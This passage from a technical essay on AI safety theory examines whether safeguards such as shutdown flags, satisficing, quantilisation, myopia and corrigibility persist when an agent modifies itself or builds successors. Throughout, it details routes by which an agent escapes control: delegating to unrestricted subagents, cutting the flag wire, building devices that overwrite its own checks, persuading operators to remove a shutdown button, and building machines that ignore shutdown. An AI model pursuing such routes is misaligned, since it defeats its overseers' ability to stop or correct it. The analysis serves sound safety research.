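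*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* gives an example of the problem. Suppose a penalty compares the result of each of the agent's actions with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent builds an assistant that shares its goal, and from then on it does nothing. Its behavior at every later step is the same as the baseline, so the penalty is zero. The assistant can pursue the goal as hard as it likes, provided it leaves the agent able to keep doing nothing. A reply to the post said designers can also count the delayed effects of each action. That would penalize some of what the assistant does, but only by making the rule more like a condition on the world.

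### Making it hereditary

A hereditary rule requires A1 to obey the flag and to build only agents that follow the same rule. It applies to every descendant but not to unrelated programs, which is roughly what the programmers wanted. The Löbian obstacle may return, depending on how A1 recognises a suitable successor.

It could use a fixed test, such as whether the successor's code contains exact copies of the flag check and the test itself, and neither can be bypassed. A1 then has to prove only that A0 will build nothing that fails the test. That is a fact about A0's design, like the lock on its output hardware, so A1 never needs to assume that what A0 proves is true. The drawback is that no generation can improve the flag check or the test, even with good reason. This is close to the special rule "always approve copies of yourself", applied to one part of the code.

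A more flexible builder would accept any design that it can prove suitable. Let R(y) mean "y obeys the flag, and every agent that y builds has R". A0 builds y only after proving R(y) in T. To establish R(A0), A1 needs to know that R(y) is true of every y that A0 might build, but it knows only that T proves R(y). It therefore needs the soundness schema for those claims, and it meets the same obstacle at the same step as before.

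There is a tempting way to avoid that step, which is to let a proof of suitability *count* as suitability. Define ψ by

ψ(y) ↔ (y obeys the flag ∨ □ψ(y)).

□ψ(y) → ψ(y) follows from the definition, so T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ψ(y). This works for every y, so the builder would accept any design, including one that ignores the flag.

As before, the difficulty disappears if the builder can see each proof for itself. Amin's proposal meets this condition by requiring every self-modification to carry a proof, and the property proved could be a rule about action as easily as a goal. The proposal concerns reflective programming languages, in which a program's meaning can change while it runs. Amin argues that progress in verification and in large language models has made these languages worth revisiting.

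A hereditary rule also requires a definition of "building an agent". A1 could leave behind a timer that writes 2 and 6 at noon, whether or not the flag is set. A timer makes no choices, so it may not count as an agent. In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one participant called identifying subagents in general "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected that it has no solution. Another replied that a penalty on later effects doesn't require identifying subagents. That seems right, but such a penalty again replaces the hereditary rule with a condition on the world.

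The table shows how the three kinds of rule apply to six versions of A0. Its entries are based on the assumption that A1 can prove the relevant facts about each design, which sets the Löbian obstacle aside.

| What A0 does | Condition on the world | Rule on A1's own acts | Hereditary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the flag and builds nothing | A1 may build it | A1 may build it | A1 may build it |
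| Ignores the flag | Forbidden | A1 may build it | Forbidden |
| Checks the flag but builds a helper that ignores it | Forbidden | A1 may build it | Forbidden |
| Checks the flag but leaves a timer that ignores it | Forbidden | A1 may build it | Allowed if a timer is not an agent |
| Checks the flag but shares the registers with an unrelated program that ignores it | Forbidden | A1 may build it | A1 may build it |
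| Cuts the wire to the flag, then writes | A1 may build it | A1 may build it | Allowed unless the rule also bans tampering |

### A special rule for self-modification

The programmers might also try to protect the safeguard's code by letting A1 edit itself only with the operator's permission. A1 could still act on the outside world whenever it can prove that the result is ∅ or G.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that a stricter rule for self-modification than for outside acts is futile, because the agent can build an outside device that makes the forbidden change. A1 could assemble a robot arm that plugs a cable into A1's memory and overwrites the flag check. Assembling the arm is an outside act, so only the looser rule applies, and that rule allows it if A1 can prove that the result will be $20 or $0.

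The argument assumes that the agent can build such a device and has some reason to. A special rule might still delay a machine that has few ways of affecting the world. But the argument seems decisive for a capable agent, and it also counts against Weaver's suggestion of restricting which parts of its code a machine may change. Amin's proofs would face the same problem if they covered only changes that a program makes to itself through the programming language. The programmers could ban anything that results in a changed flag check, but that ban would be another condition on the world, which an agent might again satisfy in unintended ways.

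The 2013 paper also describes a rule that treats internal and external acts differently in order to avoid the Löbian obstacle. An agent takes an action b only if T proves ψ(b), where ψ(b) now means:

- if b is an external act, b leads to G; and
- if b is an internal act, the agent that results from b will take a further action b′ only if T proves ψ(b′).

To justify an edit, A1 must show that its edited self will act only on proofs of ψ. That is a fact about the design, like the first line of A1's reasoning in the original example. A1 never has to show that what its edited self proves is *true*, so it never has to remove the words "T proves". An outsider who believes that T is sound can take that step and conclude that every external act leads to G, since each comes with a proof that it does. The rule also avoids the problem with the circular definition of suitability, because an external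 act requires a proof that the act itself leads to G, and a proof about proofs is not enough.

This rule could also include a safeguard. If the programmers add "and the flag is not set" to the clause on external acts, each edited version of the agent will inherit that condition without running into the Löbian obstacle.

The rule gives up the naturalistic principle, because it works only if there is a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, and real machines don't have a sharp one. Suppose A1 orders a faster processor and a technician installs it. The order acts on the outside world, but its effect is to change A1. If A1 builds A0 as a separate machine, that is an external act, so A1 must prove that it leads to G and faces the Löbian obstacle again. The test is much easier if A1 attaches the same machine to itself and counts it as an internal change. An agent with this rule would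 therefore seem to have a strong reason to treat its successors as parts of itself.

### Ties in the 2025 theorems

The expected-utility theorems avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but they still don't guarantee that an agent will keep its safeguards. Demski and colleagues prove only that their agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it could still do so when modifying itself and leaving itself alone are equally good.

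Such ties are common. The proof for UDT 1.1 relies on a tie between a self-modifying policy and its plain replacement. That tie is harmless because the two policies behave identically, but policies that behave differently can also tie. Suppose the operator sets the flag only after the $20 has been paid out, when writing to the registers no longer affects the money. An agent that cares only about the money then has no reason to keep or drop the flag rule. If it can rewire itself to ignore the flag, the theorem allows it to do so.

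The programmers could add a tie-breaking rule, such as "if in doubt, leave yourself as you are". This would settle exact ties for as long as the agent kept the rule, but the agent may be just as indifferent to keeping it. Small practical advantages could also turn a tie into a preference. If removing the flag check saves a little electricity, and electricity costs money, then two programs with the same outward behaviour differ in value. This violates the fairness assumption, on which all of these theorems depend, and the agent may strictly prefer to modify itself.

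The theorem protects the flag rule even less if following the rule can cost the agent money. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the flag will stop it from earning $20, an agent that values only money will plan from the outset to write whether or not the flag is set. It doesn't need to modify itself to remove the rule, because it can disobey it.

The theorem doesn't tell us whether the agent would break a hardware lock meant to rule out disobedience by making writing impossible while the flag is set. In the formal model of Demski and colleagues, a self-modification can only install an action that was already available in the situation concerned. Breaking the lock makes a new action available, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

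This model doesn't include rules about how an agent thinks. It treats two agents with the same policy table as the same, even if one searched for its plan for a second and the other for a year. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent would edit its source code, and say they use the table because it is simpler. The model also leaves out modifications that depend on what the current policy is.

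The 2026 extension, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, does not close the gap. It shows that the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks towards zero, and it sets ties aside because they "do not lose value". That is a good reason if only value matters, but it does not protect a rule that the agent judges to add no value. The paper calls its result reflectively stable, meaning that the agent can decide against modifying itself using only its own estimates. In Yudkowsky's sense, the term means that the agent will build only agents like itself.

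The same gap affects utility indifference, a proposal to adjust an agent's utility function so that the agent has no preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Such an agent also has no reason to keep the button working.

### Protecting more than the rule

Even an agent that firmly intended to keep the flag rule might lose what made the rule useful. Its successor could keep the instruction "stop when the flag is set" word for word but read the flag only once a day. Or it could read the flag constantly but come to believe that the sensor is faulty and that the flag is never really set. These cases illustrate why Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will tile in isolation.

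A hereditary rule would therefore have to cover how successors gather evidence and form beliefs, as well as what they do once they believe the flag is set. It would also have to cover how they judge their own successors, since a careless judge would let the other requirements lapse. Demski and colleagues would leave out only details that make no difference to a tiling argument, such as the make of the hardware, provided it runs the software faithfully.

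## Do agents with limited optimisation build successors with the same limits?

An agent can stop short of finding the best plan because it runs out of time or because its designers told it to. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent at 8 p.m. with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8.30. It doesn't have time to perfect its route to the supermarket, so it adopts a rough plan and sets off. A faster processor would let it plan the route properly, and Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might spend ten years building better hardware. An agent has good reason to remove a shortage of computing power, and it can do so by building a successor that has more.

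A restriction that designers impose on purpose might last longer, depending on whether an agent choosing under that restriction builds successors that share it.

### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper has an example in which the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The agent finds a plan with a 30 per cent chance of a result worth 10<sup>16</sup>, a 60 per cent chance of zero and a 10 per cent chance of −10<sup>16</sup>. The expected utility is

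0.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> − 0.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>,

so the satisficer accepts the plan. A slightly longer search might have turned up a plan without the 10 per cent chance of disaster, but the satisficer has no reason to look for it. If the plan is to build a successor, nothing in the rule concerns how that successor will make its own decisions.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers, because they may turn themselves into maximisers. A satisficer that counts paperclips might have a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected number of paperclips can expect at least as many as an agent in the same position that sometimes picks another, except where others would punish it for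 being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has some complicated strategy that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser work out the strategy. This may be easier where rewriting itself is simple.

The title overstates what the inequality proves. Suppose the agent expects 12 paperclips if it stays as it is and 15 if it becomes a maximiser. Both figures are above 9, so its rule permits both options without favouring either. Several readers made this objection in the comments. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the threshold by itself, while staying a satisficer might not.

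A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer that stays the same does fall short of its threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it gets 10 if it turns them down. A satisficer that wins will take the 9, because 9 is enough. Before the toss, it therefore expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and so expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the satisficer has to rewrite itself to reach its threshold.

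The trouble in the game show comes from applying the threshold again at each step. An updateless agent, which chooses its whole strategy before the toss, could plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. But it would then play exactly as a maximiser would, which Armstrong accepted. One reader pointed out that some of the restriction still survives. When several strategies clear the threshold, an updateless satisficer can still choose among them by its original rule, which needn't favour the most extreme.

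Another response is to put the limit into the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. In the game show, the agent then gets 8.5 whether or not it holds out for 10, so it has no motive to change. It would also turn down a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer would accept that gamble because the expected number is 10. But an agent with a capped utility function is still a maximiser, and it may go on counting its nine paperclips for ever to become a little surer that there are nine. The cap should last for the same reason that goals last in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, but it limits only what the agent wants, so the agent can still work as hard as possible to get it.

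Requiring the agent to keep the expected number above 9 from now on works no better. According to a reply in the same discussion, an agent that had once reached the threshold could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its estimate could not fall without new information.

So the argument usually shows that a satisficer is allowed to create a maximiser, and in some cases that it needs to. How often satisficers would do so depends on the order in which they search plans and how they break ties, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. This is not very reassuring, because "Build something that maximises this" is a short plan that works for a great many goals, so a search that tries simple plans first may reach it early. The satisficer also needn't change itself. One commenter thought the more likely danger was a separate maximising helper that keeps gathering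 resources after its builder is satisfied.

Yudkowsky calls the property designers want "mild optimisation". An agent with this property, told to paint one car pink, does so and stops, without trying to become slightly more certain that the car is pink. To last, this property would have to be reflectively stable in Yudkowsky's sense, which satisficing isn't. Yudkowsky treats it as an open problem to find a stable rule of choice that a bounded agent could follow and that designers would be happy with.

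### Better than staying the same

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use "meliorizing" for a different rule, under which an agent replaces its current policy only with one it expects to do better. The Gödel machine is the best-developed example. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher, which has axioms describing the hardware, the software (including the searcher itself), the environment and the utility function. The searcher generates programs, each paired with a proof, until one proof shows that running its program now has higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. The machine then runs that program.

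Schmidhuber proves that a machine following this procedure accepts a change only if switching now is better than continuing to search, so it doesn't simply take the first small improvement it finds. The value of not switching already includes any better programs the machine would find later, because it would keep searching.

Whether the machine accepts a change still depends on what it would otherwise have done, and the worse that is, the less a successor has to offer. Suppose an asteroid will hit Earth in an hour, and the machine finds a change that would save a tenth of the population. If its search would, within twenty minutes, find a plan to save everyone, waiting is worth more, and the machine can't prove otherwise unless its axioms are unsound. But if the search would find nothing better in time, everybody dies without the change, so it passes easily. A successor that deflects the asteroid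 and then takes permanent control of the planet might also pass, if the machine's utility function ranks that above extinction.

If the machine can prove that becoming a maximiser has higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer, its rule requires it to switch. It will also delete any restriction the designers write into its initial code, such as "stop searching after an hour", once it has proved that doing so raises expected utility. The machine can also become more limited. In Schmidhuber's example, the best course is to repeat one rewarding action for ever, as fast as possible, so the machine may delete its proof searcher and become much simpler.

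Ties matter here, as they did in the theorems of Demski and colleagues. Under the strict rule, the machine keeps a restriction that makes no difference to utility, because removing it isn't an improvement. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed rule that accepts any change provably no worse than staying the same, and under that rule the machine may drop the restriction. The two rules may differ little in practice, because the utility function accounts for the time spent on computation. Even a check that never affects the outcome takes a little time, so removing it would be a strict improvement.

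A restriction is safer as part of the utility function, because the machine may replace that function only with one that is provably better by the old function's standard. But some restrictions, such as the flag rule, are hard to express as conditions on outcomes.

### Picking at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser handles this differently, by making unusual actions rare. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The designers choose a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human in the agent's place would take each one. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1 and a human base distribution, it picks from the best tenth of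 what a human would do, measured by probability.

The safety guarantee takes only two lines to derive. Write B(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser takes it. An action outside the top group has Q(a) = 0. For an action inside the group, the agent scales up the base probability so that the group's total becomes 1, which means dividing by q. (If an action straddles the edge of the group, only part of its probability counts.) So for every action,

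Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including costs the designers never thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same kind of cost guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

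This answers Armstrong's argument for quantilisers, but not for satisficers. As MIRI put it, maximising may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. Suppose a human in the agent's position would build an unrestricted maximiser with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would then build one with probability at most 10<sup>−5</sup>, however attractive the maximiser looks. The actual probability is probably at that limit, since a plan that scores so well is almost certainly in the top tenth.

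The figure applies to one choice. If the probability of building the maximiser is 10<sup>−5</sup> per choice, the chance of building it at least once is about 1 per cent over 1,000 choices and about 63 per cent over 100,000. For the human, the chance over 100,000 choices is about 10 per cent.

The bound can give much less protection when a plan takes several steps. Suppose that building a maximiser takes six steps, and that a human who has reached any given step takes it one time in ten. The human completes all six with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>. The bound allows a quantiliser that chooses afresh at every step to take each one with probability 0.1/0.1 = 1, so it may always finish. If the agent instead quantilises once, over complete six-step plans, the probability is again at most 10<sup>−5</sup>. But then it must choose the whole plan in advance, as a UDT 1.1 agent must, and it can respond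 to what it learns only in ways it has already planned. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and an obvious reason is that the bound loosens by the same factor with every choice.

The bound also depends on the base distribution rarely building such successors. A system that imitates software engineers would routinely write and launch other programs. If a tenth or more of the base distribution's actions build some kind of successor, the bound of B(a)/q reaches 1 and no longer limits how likely the agent is to build one.

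The bound also doesn't limit what a successor does once it exists. If the cost of building a successor includes the cost of its later acts, the bound still holds, but only on average. If a maximiser would cause $1 billion of damage and a human would build one with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>, the human's expected cost is $1,000 and the quantiliser's is at most $10,000. That average may be acceptable, but in the rare case where the maximiser is built, the damage is still $1 billion.

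Even a successor that is itself a quantiliser may be less restricted than its builder. Suppose it uses its builder's behaviour as its base distribution, which seems natural if it learns by watching its builder, and again sets q to 0.1. It can then be up to ten times as likely as its builder to take a given action, and a hundred times as likely as a human. After six generations, an action that a human takes once in a million times can be a certainty. To prevent this drift, every generation would have to use the original human distribution as its base, and the quantilising rule itself gives no generation a reason to do that. Taylor's theorem shows that a single quantiliser is unlikely to do much that humans hardly ever do, but it doesn't show that quantilisers tile.

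There is also no settled way to build a quantiliser. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, a program that produces new examples like those it learned from, under a suitable condition, though it expresses doubts about what quantilising gains. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on Forethought's newsletter, a participant called training quantilisers an open problem. The risk-averse systems in that discussion value each additional gain less than the last. This risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, so it should pass to successors in the way goals do. But like the cap on paperclips, it changes which results the agent wants without limiting how hard the agent searches for them.

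### Penalties that stop at the agent's own acts

If an impact penalty compares each of the agent's acts with doing nothing, the agent can get around it by building an assistant and standing by while the assistant does the work. This is Armstrong's subagent loophole, described earlier.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each step it takes. If it does the work itself, its total penalty is 100. If it builds an assistant in one step and then stands by, its total penalty is 1. A satisficer may build an unrestricted successor, but this agent strictly prefers to, because its restriction penalises only its own acts. The harsher the penalty, the more the agent gains by delegating.

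Some penalties are instead based on the agent's power, meaning how well it could achieve a range of other goals if it tried. Building an assistant that obeys the agent increases the agent's power and so incurs a penalty, while building one that ignores the agent's orders may not. The successor with the lowest penalty may therefore be one its builder can't control, which is worse than having no penalty at all.

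The main reply, that the penalty for an action can include its delayed effects, closes the simplest version of the loophole. But the penalty can count the assistant's effects only when the agent decides whether to build it. On every later step the assistant exists whether the agent acts or not, so its effects appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The agent therefore needs to estimate everything the assistant will go on to do before building it, and by the Vingean principle it can't do this by predicting the assistant's individual acts. It would have to rely on a general fact, such as that the assistant is subject to the same penalty. But the penalty was supposed to settle whether an agent would insist on that fact.

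### Looking one step ahead

Myopia removes every motive that concerns the future, including the motive to delegate. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents "time-limited myopic" if they give no weight to later reward. Its main example is an agent that imitates a human. Such an agent would never give the human a simple plan now just because the human would be easier to imitate while carrying it out.

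Suppose an agent acts at step 1 and cares only about the reward that follows immediately. Its successor acts from step 2 onwards, so nothing the successor does can affect that reward. The agent therefore values a myopic successor, a far-sighted one and one that does nothing equally, and has no motive to keep or remove its myopia. If one version takes slightly less effort to leave behind, the agent will choose that one. It also has no reason to object if a programming error or an intruder is about to replace it with something far-sighted. Myopia may well last in a machine where changing the code takes effort, but only because of that effort, and on a different machine the far-sighted version might take less.

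Evan Hubinger and others wanted a kind of myopia that rules out deception without making an agent useless. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* modifies causal decision theory so that an agent in effect plans as if nothing it does could influence any agent's decisions, including its own later ones. The LCDT agent (the L is for "lonely") starts with a diagram of the world in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points stand for agents' decisions. On each path from its current decision to another decision, it cuts the last arrow. It then uses a fixed guess about how those other decisions will go and picks the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram.

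The LCDT proposal includes small test problems, some of which add a decision about which algorithm the agent will run. In one, the agent scores a point if it matches a human who chooses one action a quarter of the time and another three-quarters of the time. Agents using causal decision theory or LCDT both leave their algorithm unchanged. In a harder version, the agent must imitate a large arrangement of simulated humans, and modifying itself can also alter its internal model of them. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory will tamper with the model, for example by making the simulated humans always choose the same action so that they are easy to match. The LCDT agent has cut the causal arrows out of the self-modification decision, so it sees no benefit in tampering and is indifferent. The proposal assumes that an indifferent agent will do nothing, because that takes the least effort.

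LCDT[1] is a variant of LCDT that lets influence pass through one decision before it cuts the arrows. It modifies itself in every test problem that offers the option, apart from the simple imitation problem. At least in these problems, even a little foresight about its later decisions makes an agent much less stable, and the agent is indifferent to its successors only if it completely ignores its influence on them.

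This blindness greatly limits what an LCDT agent can do. It has no reason to ask somebody to open a door, since it plans as if the request could have no effect. LCDT's proposers expect it to be useful mainly for simulating other systems. One commenter observed that an LCDT agent whose reward comes from a human regards all its actions as equally good. The commenter also couldn't see how the treatment of self-modification would extend to an agent that makes several decisions in a row, which is the case that matters most for tiling.

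An LCDT agent can still take account of some things it might build, because it cuts arrows only to points that its model labels as agents. If the model describes a human as a collection of moving parts, the protection disappears, and presumably the same is true of a half-built successor that the model describes as a pile of components. This is the same difficulty as with the timer. Hubinger and colleagues also note that an LCDT agent can pursue long plans as long as they don't work through an agent. It might start building a paperclip factory because it has a fixed guess that its later self will probably carry on with the work. They suggest that a better account of such guesses would be a first step towards ruling these plans out.

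### Small errors, compounded

Most agents in the formal literature discount the future, so a reward counts for a little less with each step it is delayed. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that if a discounting agent optimises imperfectly, it can build successors that get exponentially worse, even if it is nearly rational itself.

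In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy that will make the next choice. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ, a number below 1. The most an agent can get from any point onwards is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent is an ε-optimiser if its choice gives a total within ε of the best available.

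Suppose that by step t an agent's policies have changed so much that, measured from step t, it has lost δ compared with keeping its original policy. Discounted to the first step, that loss is only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ. An ε-optimiser at the first step can't accept a loss above ε, so δ is at most ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), at which point the agent may have lost all it could. The paper also constructs agents whose losses come within a factor of γ of the limit.

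With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01, a thousandth of the total of 10, and grows about tenfold every 22 steps, so by step 67 it covers the full total. For example, a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing useful loses 0.9<sup>66</sup> × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, as measured from the start, so an ε-optimiser may accept it. An agent that couldn't modify itself would apply its original standard again at step 67 and still come within 0.01 of the best, whereas the self-modifying agent has left that step to a successor with no such standard. With γ = 0.99 the decline takes about 920 steps, and as γ approaches zero the possible damage moves towards the next step, as with the myopic agent.

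The other imperfections that Tětek and colleagues study don't have this effect. The table gives the worst losses for γ = 0.9, out of a possible 10. In the last three rows, the agent optimises perfectly but its knowledge is flawed.

| What is wrong with the agent | Worst-case loss | With ε = 0.01 | Grows over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best by up to ε | ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, all 10 by step 67 | Yes, exponentially |
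| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | No |
| Its predictions are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | No |
| It discounts the future too steeply | Depends on the true and the mistaken discount factor | – | No |

An agent with a slightly wrong goal protects that goal, so its successors are wrong to the same degree. But an agent that optimises imperfectly can build a successor that optimises worse, which can in turn build one that is worse still. If the agent optimises perfectly (ε = 0), the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies.

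The model does not distinguish between reasons an agent might fall short. The cause could be a shortage of computing power or a deliberate rule such as "accept anything within 0.01 of the best". This suggests that the slack designers leave to make an agent mild also lets its successors drift. The drift needn't be towards harder optimisation, which was Armstrong's worry. The theorem shows only that later policies may serve the original goal badly, whether by doing nothing or by doing harm.

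These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, that its utility function does not depend directly on whether it does, and that nobody can correct it. Measured by the agent's own discounted utility, the total loss never exceeds ε. The result is worrying only for designers who care about step 67 for its own sake and added the discount for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think this is the likely situation.

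The errors in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* don't grow in this way, but the two results are compatible. The 2026 theorem measures the error when the agent decides whether to modify itself. At that moment, the loss in Tětek and colleagues' model is also at most ε. They get exponential growth by measuring the same loss later, without the discount.

An agent that knew its judgement was imperfect might be more careful about what it built. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, but they see a difficulty, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

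## Would a corrigible agent build corrigible successors by default?

Unlike the limits on optimisation described so far, the original definition of corrigibility includes a rule about successors. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires at least four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems, so it may create only agents that are also corrigible. Recursive corrigibility extends this last condition to every agent the original agent has an incentive to create, and to the agents those create in turn.

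For the shutdown problem, the toy version with a single button, they turn these ideas into five requirements on the agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands.
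5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>, the programmers' first attempt at writing down its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that meets all five.

### A property that other people may remove

For corrigibility to last, an agent must refuse to remove it but let authorised people do so. The agent can't protect its corrigibility from everyone, as a paperclip maximiser protects its goal, because an agent that defended its corrigibility against its own programmers wouldn't be corrigible. Demski's 2024 definition of tiling is compatible with this requirement, since it rules out only changes that the agent makes to itself.

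A rule that depends on who makes the change is easy to abuse. It forbids an agent that would do better without a shutdown button from cutting the button's wire, but the agent could persuade the operator to cut it, and the change would then count as authorised. The rule therefore protects corrigibility only if the ban on manipulation also holds. The successor must also answer to the operators. If A1 builds an A0 that shuts down only when A1 tells it to, the operators have lost control of A0. There seems to be no clean answer when an operator orders the agent to build a machine that nobody can switch off. Obeying violates the fourth condition for corrigibility, and refusing is hard to reconcile with the first.

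Adding a shutdown routine to an agent that still wants paperclips achieves none of this, because the agent will delete the routine if it can, as Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out. The programmers need an agent that *wants* to shut down when the shutdown button is pressed, and so would write the routine itself if the routine were missing.

### Utility indifference

In the 2015 model, the agent takes an action a, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A second utility function, U<sub>S</sub>, rewards a proper shutdown, which includes shutting down anything the agent has built.

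The simplest mixture uses U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. But one of these outcomes will usually be worth more to the agent. If shutdown is worth less, the agent will try to prevent a press. If shutdown is worth more, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that the programmers want to stop it.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, makes the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

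- U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and
- U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a].

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. By the time of a press, f(a) is fixed, so the agent maximizes U<sub>S</sub> by shutting down, which satisfies Requirement 1.

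Soares and colleagues test the proposal on an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. In an example with invented numbers, software that halts the machines when the button is pressed takes a little longer to write, which lowers U<sub>N</sub> from 100 to 99. After a press, U<sub>S</sub> is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep running. The chance of a press is 10 per cent, but the agent can give up 5 units of utility to install a lock that cuts it to 1 per cent.

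| Plan | U<sub>N</sub> if no press | U<sub>S</sub> if pressed | Chance of a press | Expected value, simple mixture | Expected value, indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that halt, no lock | 99 | 0 | 10% | 89.1 | 99 |
| Machines that halt, lock on the button | 94 | 0 | 1% | 93.1 | 94 |
| Machines that ignore the button, no lock | 100 | −1,000 | 10% | −10 | 100 |

Under the simple mixture, the agent locks the button. Under indifference, it leaves the button alone, because locking it would lower its utility by 5 and bring no benefit. But it builds machines that ignore the button. For that plan, the compensation f is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so after a press the agent gets −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent expects more compensation the worse the machines behave after a press. Under neither rule does the agent choose the first plan, the one the programmers wanted.

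This doesn't depend on the numbers. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser that believes nobody ever will. An agent with that belief has no reason to give its successors a working button. It won't accept even the smallest loss of U<sub>N</sub> to avoid a loss of U<sub>S</sub> of any size.

Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards the agent for expecting a bad shutdown. Designers could instead recalculate the correction at every step without letting the agent take the later values into account. But then the agent won't approve of later versions of itself that use a different correction, so the design fails to tile for another reason.

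### What the 2015 paper concedes

The paper that proposes the construction says it "fails entirely" to meet requirement 4. It also violates requirements 2 and 3. Suppose U<sub>N</sub> is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press] rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could make the coin land heads. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads instead, the agent would remove it.

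Soares and colleagues think that a different treatment of "if nobody presses the button" might fix this second fault. They are less hopeful about successors, because compensating the agent for a bad shutdown is central to how the method works. They also see a conflict between requirements 4 and 5, since an agent that behaves exactly like a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser before a press can't also devote resources to its successors' buttons. It is also unclear how much the agent should devote to them. Without a limit, it might use up vast resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

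They assumed that U<sub>S</sub> exists, although it is hard to say what shutting down means for an agent halfway through putting up a building. They suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Later constructions by Holtman, Thornley, Hudson and Nayebi try to do better.

### Wanting what the operators want

Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, instead describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, roughly what the overseer would approve of if asked now. People generally want a machine to stop when they press the off button, so the agent stops, and the designers don't need to balance one incentive against another.

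In the construction project, this agent would ask which software the operator wants, and the operator would gladly give up one point to get machines that halt. It therefore seems that the agent would give up about as much for its successors' shutdown buttons as the operator would want it to.

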